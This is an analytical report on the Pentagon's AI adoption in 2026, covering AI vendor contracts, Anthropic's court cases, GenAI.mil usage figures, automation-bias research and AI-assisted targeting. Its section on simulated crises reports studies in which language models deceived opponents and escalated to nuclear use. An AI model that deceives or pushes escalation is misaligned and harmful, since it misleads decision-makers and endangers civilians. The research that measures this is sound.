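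Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quoted Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank Center for a New American Security as saying it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law. He blamed the distrust between the two sides on the lack of clear, current rules. A former Pentagon official disagreed, telling Axios that existing policy on AI and autonomous weapons was sufficient. There may be enough policy, but the department can rewrite its own policies at any time.

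### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, contains the main clauses of its contract for classified work. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes." OpenAI also names three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores.

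The clause on weapons is weaker than the red line. It says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." No law requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only an appropriate level of human judgment, so the clause adds little to the department's existing policy.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models. They run in cloud data centers, not on drones or other equipment in the field, and the company says this rules out fully autonomous weapons. Cloud delivery is a real obstacle to such weapons, because a drone that depends on a distant data center is useless once the enemy jams its radio. But while the connection works, a model in the cloud could still pick the drone's target.

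OpenAI strengthened the contract's limits on surveillance within days. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the company added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the department has bought. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

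The ban on using purchased data goes beyond the law and comes close to what Anthropic had wanted. The department accepted it three days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's blacklisting, so Warren's question about what the department offered to whom is a good one.

The ban still has a gap because it covers only "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst searches purchased location records for a foreign spy and the model also lists the Americans who met him, nobody has deliberately tracked those Americans. Warren asked whether the eight contracts allow this kind of untargeted surveillance.

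Critics also worry that the department could change the rules the contract depends on. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that the department can rewrite many of them at any time. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

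OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. It keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around its models, including classifiers that flag forbidden requests. Engineers with security clearances help run the system, presumably from inside the classified network. OpenAI says it can therefore check for itself whether the department respects the red lines. The department accepted OpenAI's openly greater control, even though it had called Anthropic a danger partly because of the control Anthropic might have over Claude.

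Much less is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Warren cites a press report that xAI had agreed by 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, to put Grok on classified systems. Hegseth said at the meeting that other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Google's and xAI's May agreements allow lawful operational use, but in July Warren was still asking what else was in them.

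The differences between the companies' contracts could matter because the department's application builders can choose among several companies' models, as Sankar said. If OpenAI's contract bars tracking Americans with purchased data and another company's does not, an analyst can use the other company's model for the same tracking. OpenAI's limit would then apply to its own model without protecting the Americans in the database. This is the best argument for putting such limits in a law, which would cover every supplier.

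### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company challenged both labels, and has won one case and lost the other.

The first law, which dates from 2010, allows the secretary to keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might use the supplier's products to sabotage or subvert those systems. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She called the government's sweeping measures "illegal and baseless."

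The department's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the label. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. After the company showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage an update. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

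Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violates the First Amendment. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

The second law, from 2018, is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three appeals judges in Washington, in their ruling of 25 September, read it as covering the risk that "any person," not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude through training, and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

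The majority also took the danger in combat seriously. It was concerned about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," Reuters reported.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage," she thought the word covered only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

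The two courts disagree less about the laws than their rulings suggest. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They do disagree about the government's motive. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin's account fits the sequence of events better, because Hegseth announced the label before anyone had written down a security reason for it. But the majority has a point that refusing a contract term is not simply expressing an opinion.

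Its reading of the law could reach far beyond Anthropic, because every company that trains a model teaches it to refuse some requests. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI, for example, says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but it would now have to consider whether the department might then call it a security risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

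In the Washington case, retired senior officers and former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. AFPI says its own brief was the only one supporting the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on a small sample of three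 major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive. For now, the second label still keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

### What Congress could do

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle what the military may do with AI. The courts are deciding whether the department may punish a supplier for setting conditions, and the department could still buy models from companies that set none. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* expresses doubt that any contract could have prevented misuse, and looks to Congress for rules covering all government use of AI.

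The Brennan Center for Justice wants Congress to make the Pentagon explain how it uses AI, what it spends, and which risks and failures it knows about. Under its proposals, Congress would also require testing before and during the use of any system that could endanger troops, civilians or Americans' privacy. It would restrict autonomous weapons in line with the laws of war and rebuild the testing office that Hegseth cut.

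The Brennan Center recommends the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to stop government agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process. An analyst looking for a foreign spy would then need a court's permission for records that the department can now buy. That would slow some legitimate searches, and Congress might want an exception for emergencies.

These proposals answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, because elected lawmakers would set the limits. They wouldn't remove his worry about speed, since mandatory tests take time whoever orders them. The defense policy act for fiscal 2027 is an obvious place for such rules, but it is unclear whether the final version will include any.

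### The Super Intelligence Office

Finding out who runs the department's AI programs has also become harder. The CDAO changed its name in November because President Trump had told federal agencies in a September executive order to call AI "super intelligence." The office's work and its head have not changed, and the new name does not mean that it has built a superintelligence, researchers' term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people.

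The office also redesigned its website and moved it from AI.mil to SI.mil. On 24 November, Vincent reported that basic information about the office's priorities and structure had disappeared. The leadership page, which had once listed other officials, now showed only Stanley and his deputy, Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not describe the other senior positions, and an anonymous source suggested that several were vacant.

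Savan Kong, who was the department's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal and that openness about leadership during a transition builds trust. The office was still changing the site in late November, so some of the information may return. A missing list of officials is less serious than eight unpublished contracts. But a Senate aide following up Warren's question about how the department checks AI-generated targets now has two names to try, and neither man runs Maven day to day.

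## Does heavy use of GenAI.mil show that it works?

The usage figures that Warren criticized are some evidence of success, though weak. Few people keep using a tool that wastes their time unless someone makes them, so the strength of that evidence depends on how many people use GenAI.mil, how often they return and how much choice they have.

### The published counts

Officials have announced a new total about once a month. Some totals come from official documents, such as the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and others from speeches. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) and *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* each covered one speech, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) covered another. SOAA, an association for special operations troops, repeats the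 total from the 1 May announcement in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Table entries in quotation marks are exact words, and the rest are paraphrases.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Michael, looking back in June 2026 | just 80,000 AI users | DefenseScoop |
| 2 February 2026 | Unnamed Pentagon official | "1.1 million unique users" | DefenseScoop |
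| 9 February | Department release | "surpassed one million unique users" | War Department |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary under Michael | more than 1.2 million discrete users | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | Department release | 1.3 million personnel | SOAA |
| 14 May | Stanley | "over 1.2 million users" | Stanley |
| 14 May | Michael | over 1.4 million users | Michael's testimony |
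| By 22 May | Michael's office, on LinkedIn | 1.3 million users | CDO Magazine |
| Mid-June | Michael | "one-and-a-half-million people" who are "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | CDAO release | "Over 1.6 million Department personnel have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO |
| Early July | Stanley | almost 1.7 million users | Kelley |
| 22 September | Mazol | 1.7 million "have used GenAI.mil," with "about half a million power users" | Harper |
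| Late September | Stanley | more than 2 million users in one week | Graham |

The department does not appear to have published a newer total by early December.

The starting figure is the least reliable. Michael gave 80,000 as the number of AI users in December 2025, but Mazol gave the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. SOAA reports that about 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, the Air Force laboratory's chatbot, which closed on 31 December. Both numbers could be right if 80,000 people used AI regularly in early 2025 and 700,000 tried NIPRGPT at some point. Most of the totals for GenAI.mil also include everyone who ever tried it, so 700,000 is the fairer starting point. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) refers to the rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million users, but if the count starts at 700,000, the number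 of users roughly doubled.

Most of the growth came early. GenAI.mil gained its first 1.1 million users in the eight weeks after the launch campaign began. The next 600,000 took another five months.

GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users, which is 49 percent of the workforce if it numbers 3.5 million, as Michael says, or 57 percent if it numbers 3 million, as Mazol says. Glassman doubts that the share will ever reach 100 percent, because many of the department's people are mechanics who spend their days "turning wrenches." He called the number of users "an interesting indicator" and said he cared more about efficiency.

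### Unique, weekly and daily users

A unique user is someone who has opened the platform at least once. A weekly user has opened it in a given week, and a daily user on a given day. Suppose all 100 people in an office log in on the morning Hegseth's email arrives, but only 30 use the platform in a typical week and 10 on a typical day. A press officer could truthfully report 100, 30 or 10 users. The number of unique users can never fall, even if nobody logs in again.

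Michael blurred the difference in June when he said that a million and a half people were "using AI every day." *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil. Michael was speaking off the cuff and may only have meant that AI had become an everyday tool for many people.

The literal reading, 1.5 million daily users, is hard to believe. Later that month the CDAO said 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil, so almost everyone who had tried it would have had to use it every day. That many daily users would also have sent far more than the 57 million prompts (typed questions and instructions) that users had sent by late May. At one prompt each per day, they would have reached that total in 38 days.

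Mazol's estimate in September is more useful. He said there were about half a million "power users" who "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day to do their jobs." He did not explain how he arrived at the number, but it would mean that about one in six of the department's people routinely used the platform.

Stanley's figure of 2 million in one week is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, which should include everyone who used the platform that week. The two reports came out a day apart, but Mazol may have been repeating the total from early July, before ChatGPT and Grok were added. Even then, Stanley's figure would require at least 300,000 new users and nearly every earlier user to log in during the same week. Stanley may instead have added up the users of each product, so that someone who tried Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok was counted three times. Without a definition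 of what it counts, Stanley's figure is a poor guide to how many people use GenAI.mil.

### Two prompts a week

The LinkedIn post from Michael's office in May allows a better estimate of how much people use the platform. It reported 57 million prompts and 1.3 million users, which is about 44 prompts per user, or two a week over five months. The true rate is a little higher because some users joined late, but most had joined by early February.

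Two prompts a week is not much. The laboratory manager might need ten prompts to finish a draft of her statement of work from the handbook, so 44 prompts would cover four such drafts between December and May. That could still save her several days if the drafts were good.

An average also doesn't show the difference between heavy and light users. If there were already half a million power users in May and they wrote nine-tenths of the prompts, each would have sent about 100, or roughly one per working day. The remaining 800,000 people would have sent about seven each in five months, which is closer to trying the tool than to using it regularly.

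Users had also uploaded 6.9 million documents, about five each. CDO Magazine, citing the post, reported 870,000 sessions with agents, fewer than one per user.

### How many agents there are

The numbers for agents vary even more. Glassman said on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 in two weeks, though Agent Designer had been available for six weeks. Three weeks later Stanley told Congress that the platform had "deployed over 60,000 AI agents." In its June release, the CDAO put the number at "hundreds of thousands," but about a week later Stanley cited more than 100,000 custom agents, Edwards reported.

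Both numbers in Stanley's testimony may have come from a draft several weeks old, since his figure of 1.2 million users matches the one Glassman gave in April. He may also have counted only agents that their builders had released to other people, while Glassman counted every agent. The "hundreds of thousands" in the June release could refer to sessions, since 870,000 sessions with agents would fit. The department has not explained the differences, but the most plausible total for early July is a little over 100,000, because Glassman and Stanley both gave that figure for agents that staff had built.

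Agents save time only if people use them. If there were 100,000 agents in May, each had been used in about nine sessions on average, including its builder's tests. Some teams probably use a good agent every day, while many other agents may be experiments that their builders soon abandoned. The department could settle this by publishing the number of agents that more than one person had used in the past month.

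### How freely people use it

Some of the use is compulsory. Hegseth ordered everyone to log in, and the Navy made the platform mandatory. Glassman said that staff are "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. In September an official who wants his staff to learn a new skill told Vincent that they may not bring him a product they haven't run through AI at least once. Each of those runs adds to the usage figures whether or not it improves the product.

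The department has also closed some alternatives. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT, and the CDAO moved its policy search to GenAI.mil in June, so longtime users of the old search became GenAI.mil users without doing anything new. Hegseth's plan to tie funding to usage adds to the pressure to use the platform.

However, pressure explains a first visit better than a daily habit, because people can obey an order to log in once and then forget about it. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was still a waiting list. They were only about 3 percent of users, but people seldom wait for a course on a tool they consider useless. The half million power users, if Mazol is right about them, are therefore evidence that the platform helps many people with something, though it is much harder to find out how much it helps them.

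### Who measured the time saved

The CDAO wrote in June that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days." It named no task, office or method of measurement.

Michael gave a more specific example in his June talk. He imagined an employee who has to report to Congress every year and asks GenAI.mil to draft the report from "all the papers," cutting the staff time from 200 hours to five. He did not name a report, and he may have been describing what is possible rather than a real case. The employee in his example also already has all the papers. In practice, much of the work on such a report is getting figures from other offices, settling disagreements over them and having superiors and lawyers approve the text. If drafting takes 80 of the 200 hours, a model that writes the draft instantly still leaves 120 hours of work.

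Even at face value, the savings in this example are modest for an organization this large. Rogelberg cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, showing that the department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would free up about 273,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 140 full-time employees in a department of more than 3 million people.

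Glassman did describe an actual report to Congress, though he didn't identify it. The team responsible had lost people, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years." But they were rating their own work, after their boss had told them to use the tool. The praise would have been more convincing if the congressional staff who received the report had compared it with earlier ones without knowing how it was written.

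His story does show one way AI can help an office without making it look more productive. The department lost what Glassman called "some really, really good people" through its resignation program. If AI helps the remaining staff still finish the report on time, the office benefits even though its output hasn't increased.

The operations order that the XVIII Airborne Corps wrote in six weeks is better evidence, because it is a specific product that can be compared with an earlier one. But officials disagree about how long the work used to take, and they haven't published a comparison of the two orders' quality. Three officers from the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade described a smaller example for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During training at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade's staff talked through a plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed them. Thirty minutes later,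 an AI tool had turned the transcript into an operations order in the correct Army format. The tool may not have run on GenAI.mil, and the officers called the result a first draft. A commander also needs to know how long it takes to turn such a draft into an order that is ready to sign.

Glassman does not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared the task to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. He has a point about the department as a whole, because nobody can add up the time saved on every email. But an office can time how long one kind of document takes before and after a change, and the department's claims are about tasks of this kind.

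Michael said his office does case studies of what people use GenAI.mil for, so it may know more than it has published. But a case study of a popular use doesn't necessarily measure its results.

### What users say

Early opinions differed widely. DefenseScoop interviewed troops and officials for *The era of GenAI.mil is here* about a week after the December 2025 launch. An infantry corporal had used the platform to write his company's standard operating procedures, and it had covered points he hadn't thought of. He received a lot of praise for the result, but warned that people have to check everything the model writes.

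A reservist tried GenAI.mil on 60-day training plans. The plans were usable but lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop," bland text that could have been about anything. Such problems are typical of general models. He still expected the platform to save him time in the future. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force had decided not to use it until someone told him which tasks it was for.

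Some of the harshest criticism came from people who knew the older tools. One defense official said users were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, and was alarmed that the Google model drew on web content by default. Users could turn this off, but nobody had trained them, so most would not know to look for the setting. A senior Army official, however, thought Gemini was one of the best models his people had received, if not the best.

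By May 2026 the platform had improved, but users still had trouble with the last steps of a task. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works on training for the military's personnel recovery agency, tested it for DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. He built an agent that wrote a news briefing every morning, but he couldn't get it to email the briefing to his team or even to himself. The model could analyze survey results from a PDF but couldn't put them in a downloadable spreadsheet, so he would have had to copy the text and build the table by hand. It often failed when he asked for a formatted document. It also retained nothing between conversations, so users had to explain their preferences again each time.

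These faults matter for the claims about time. If a model analyzes a survey in one minute but the user then spends an hour building the spreadsheet, someone counting prompts would still record a success. Schaeffer wrote before the platform added ChatGPT and Grok, which may have solved some of these problems. He praised the department for its secure system and steady updates.

In September the official who requires his staff to use AI told Vincent, "I'll use it for anything I can," but added that it was not perfect. The official who reported doing four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with Claude warned the department not to "oversell where we are." This official also complained of being unable to build agents or connect other software to the platform. Schaeffer, however, had built an agent in May and described a new connection for developers, which often failed. The official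 may have lacked access to these features, or may have meant agents that can work across email and files, which Schaeffer couldn't build either. Neither the official's comparison of 20 minutes with four hours nor Michael's of five hours with 200 has been verified.

These are only a few people, most of them anonymous, and they may have spoken to reporters because they had strong opinions, so their accounts don't show what the average user thinks. But the enthusiastic accounts are mostly about drafting and editing, while the frustrated users often wanted to connect the platform to the rest of their work. The Army's doctrine writers fit this pattern. Task & Purpose reported that they use GenAI.mil to get ideas, correct grammar and analyze reports from exercises.

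### The missing evaluation

No inspector general, GAO or military service appears to have published an evaluation of whether GenAI.mil helps the people who use it.

The department's inspector general came closest to examining whether GenAI.mil works when it opened a review of AI policy on 29 June 2026. The review will check whether the department has acted on earlier recommendations. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists five earlier evaluations with open recommendations, including one from 2024 on how the CDAO governs and buys AI. None of the five is about GenAI.mil, and two concern quantum technology.

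GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the department, but focused on how agencies buy AI and what difficulties they face. For a study of generative AI across the government, GAO reviewed the lists of AI uses that 11 agencies had submitted, but the department is exempt from submitting one. Outsiders therefore can't see what the department uses AI for or how well each use works.

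The department's record with older software is not encouraging. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), published six months before GenAI.mil opened, examined 24 of the department's business systems and found that the department had not reported required performance measures, such as customer satisfaction, for all of them. GAO (2026) plans to monitor the costs, performance and outcomes of each of its own AI use cases, and the department could do the same.

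A useful test would start with one common task, such as writing statements of work at the Defense Logistics Agency. Managers would randomly assign half of a set of similar purchases to staff who draft with GenAI.mil and half to staff who draft without it. They would record all the hours spent on each document, including corrections by supervisors and lawyers. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts involved AI would count the errors. A few months later, someone would check how many contracts had needed changes because the statement of work was wrong.

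Total time matters because AI can move work from the writer to the reviewer. Suppose a document used to take 40 hours to draft and 10 to review. With GenAI.mil, it takes 10 hours to draft but 25 to review, because reviewers have to check every rule number. An office that timed only the drafting would report a saving of 75 percent, although the total time fell by only 30 percent. If the new contracts also needed more changes later, there might be no saving.

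Everyone has had access to the platform since December 2025, so the department can no longer compare people who have it with people who don't. But it could use a lottery to decide who on its training waiting list is trained first, then compare their work with that of the people still waiting. This would measure the effect of the training rather than of the whole platform, though it might also show which tasks benefit. The GenAI.mil Task Force could also have visited willing units in random order and compared each unit it had helped with those next on its list.

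The department could get some better figures without running an experiment. The platform's log-in records should show how many of the people who first tried it in December 2025 were still using it in June, and how often. The department could publish those figures next to the total number of unique users.

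## Do faster decisions mean better ones?

Officers who choose targets in Maven need correct decisions even more than quick ones. In March, early in the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Supporters expect this because software can do the searching, copying and sorting, which leaves officers more time to think. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks they have less time. He told O'Connor that officers get very little time to check whether a proposed target is legitimate, and that "mistakes will be made."

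Both could be right about the software, but they disagree about what commanders do with the time it saves. If Maven cuts the work on one target from two hours to ten minutes, a commander can have his staff spend the remaining time checking that target or preparing eleven more. Feldstein believes militaries mostly choose to prepare more, because they use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible.

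### Speed, volume and accuracy

Official claims tend to conflate the speed, number, and accuracy of decisions. Stanley's testimony on the Iran campaign gave figures for time and the number of targets. Cooper's "smarter decisions" is a claim about accuracy, but neither man seems to have published a figure for the share of decisions that were right.

In a hypothetical example, a targeting staff has 100 working hours a day. Without AI, it approves 50 targets, and 4 percent of them are wrong. With AI, it can either approve ten times as many or spend the time it saves on checking.

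| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI, ten times the targets | With AI, same number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets approved per day | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Staff time per target | 2 hours | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| Share that are wrong | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Wrong targets per day | 2 | 5 | 1 every four days |

In the middle column, the staff's error rate falls by three-quarters, but the staff approves more than twice as many wrong targets. The number of wrong targets is the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate, so it rises whenever decisions grow by a larger factor than the error rate falls. An official could therefore truthfully report that AI had cut the error rate even though more civilians were dying.

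Supporters have a good reply. Suppose the war requires strikes on a fixed list of 5,000 targets. At the old error rate, 200 of them would be wrong, and the work would take 100 days. With AI, 50 would be wrong, and the work would take 10 days. The extra errors appear only if commanders use the new capacity to lengthen the list.

The evidence from Iran on this point is thin. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relayed a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list was mostly exhausted, though the fighting continued. Outsiders can't tell how long the list would have been without Maven.

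The share of wrong targets also depends partly on how much uncertainty commanders choose to accept. Early press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected combatants in Gaza as targets, suggested that officers had only seconds to approve each one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) considers that account probably incorrect and argues that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If commanders will strike at 80 percent confidence, about one strike in five will be wrong, even if the software's estimates are perfectly accurate and reviewers have plenty of time.

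### How people handle a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is trusting one's own judgment over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable.

Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who welcomed the department's access to frontier models, has studied both with Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively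 tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI over-relied on it the most, just as people who know a little about other subjects tend to be the most overconfident. The department therefore has reason to take its training waiting list seriously, since many people who started using AI because Hegseth told them to probably know only a little about it.

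In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. Each participant judged ten aircraft and had either ten or seven seconds for each. The main analysis used the five easier pictures, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide.

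The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Both percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The result for algorithm aversion is harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people dismiss good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. They say the count covers only trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But it includes 516 trials by cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice. In many of the "rejections," therefore, the cadet's first answer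 was probably already right and there was nothing to change.

Algorithm aversion can kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Having people make the final decision protects civilians only if the decision-makers are calm enough to judge well.

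Cadets also changed their answer nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This is sensible, but it means that officers using a system like Maven depend on whoever declares it tested. If the department gives a tool that label after a short trial, well-trained officers will trust it too much because they reasonably rely on the label.

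Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen Maven get 500 targets right has little reason to open the file on the next one. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people are less likely to catch them, so improving the model may reduce wrong strikes by less than tests of the model alone would suggest.

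The participants received invented advice, not a real model's output, so the results do not go out of date with each new release. The results may still change as people get used to AI, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most of them had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues do not report what difference the shorter time limit made, so the experiment provides little evidence about speed itself. The cadets also worked alone for about twelve minutes, whereas several people normally review a target and may catch each other's mistakes or each assume that somebody else has checked.

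### The Army's figures

The Army's best-known figures come from the XVIII Airborne Corps, which has used Maven in its exercises for years. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on an earlier Georgetown University study, report that the corps cut the time it needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people performed comparably to a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that depended on more than 2,000 support staff.

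The savings in time and labor are impressive. "Comparable" performance suggests that accuracy did not suffer, but the figures do not include the share of targets that each group got right. Cutting the staff so much also removes people who might have noticed a mistake, even if most of the 2,000 never looked at a target file. The Army does not appear to have published a trial that counts the errors similar staffs make on the same targets with and without Maven. Nor does it appear to have published a similar trial for the operations order that the corps wrote with GenAI.mil.

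### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have more often tested what large language models recommend in crises that could lead to war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. The models deceived their opponents and reasoned about what the other side believed. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold, according to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

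An earlier wargame by Rivera and colleagues (2024) produced similar results with older models, including GPT-4. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes its design. Eight copies of a model each played a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first in every scenario, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the researchers found no pattern they could have used to predict the escalations.

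Neither experiment shows that people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by giving a US–China crisis scenario to both language models and national security experts. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario." The models' sensitivity to such changes may be the more useful finding for a planner. If two officers describe the same crisis in slightly different words and get different advice, at least one of them has bad advice, and neither can tell.

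These results apply only partly to the department's models. Staff on GenAI.mil have had Gemini 3.0 Flash since April, so at least one of Payne's three models was in official use. ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4 Terra, a close successor to another of the three. The companies have since released stronger models, which may be more or less cautious. Researchers need to repeat such tests with each new model, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) makes that easier by providing a standard set of scenarios on escalation, proliferation and arms control.

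The simulations also gave the models a role that the department says it does not give them. A staff officer who asks a model for three ways to respond to a blockade will read the answers, discuss them and probably discard most of them. But all three could be more aggressive than the options she would have thought of herself, and she could choose the mildest and consider it moderate. None of the simulations tested for this, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows the right answer to an imaginary crisis.

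### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

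The UN mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was an American war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. The two strikes killed at least 178 civilians, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The investigators said American forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

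No published official inquiry has tied a strike in this war to AI-supported targeting. Pentagon investigators delivered their findings on Minab to Central Command in April. An official later said the release was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes, which required further study, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The department still had not released the findings on 26 November.

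Journalists have learned more, but their anonymous sources do not entirely agree. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame. A Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign had told Semafor that humans rather than AI were responsible. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database.

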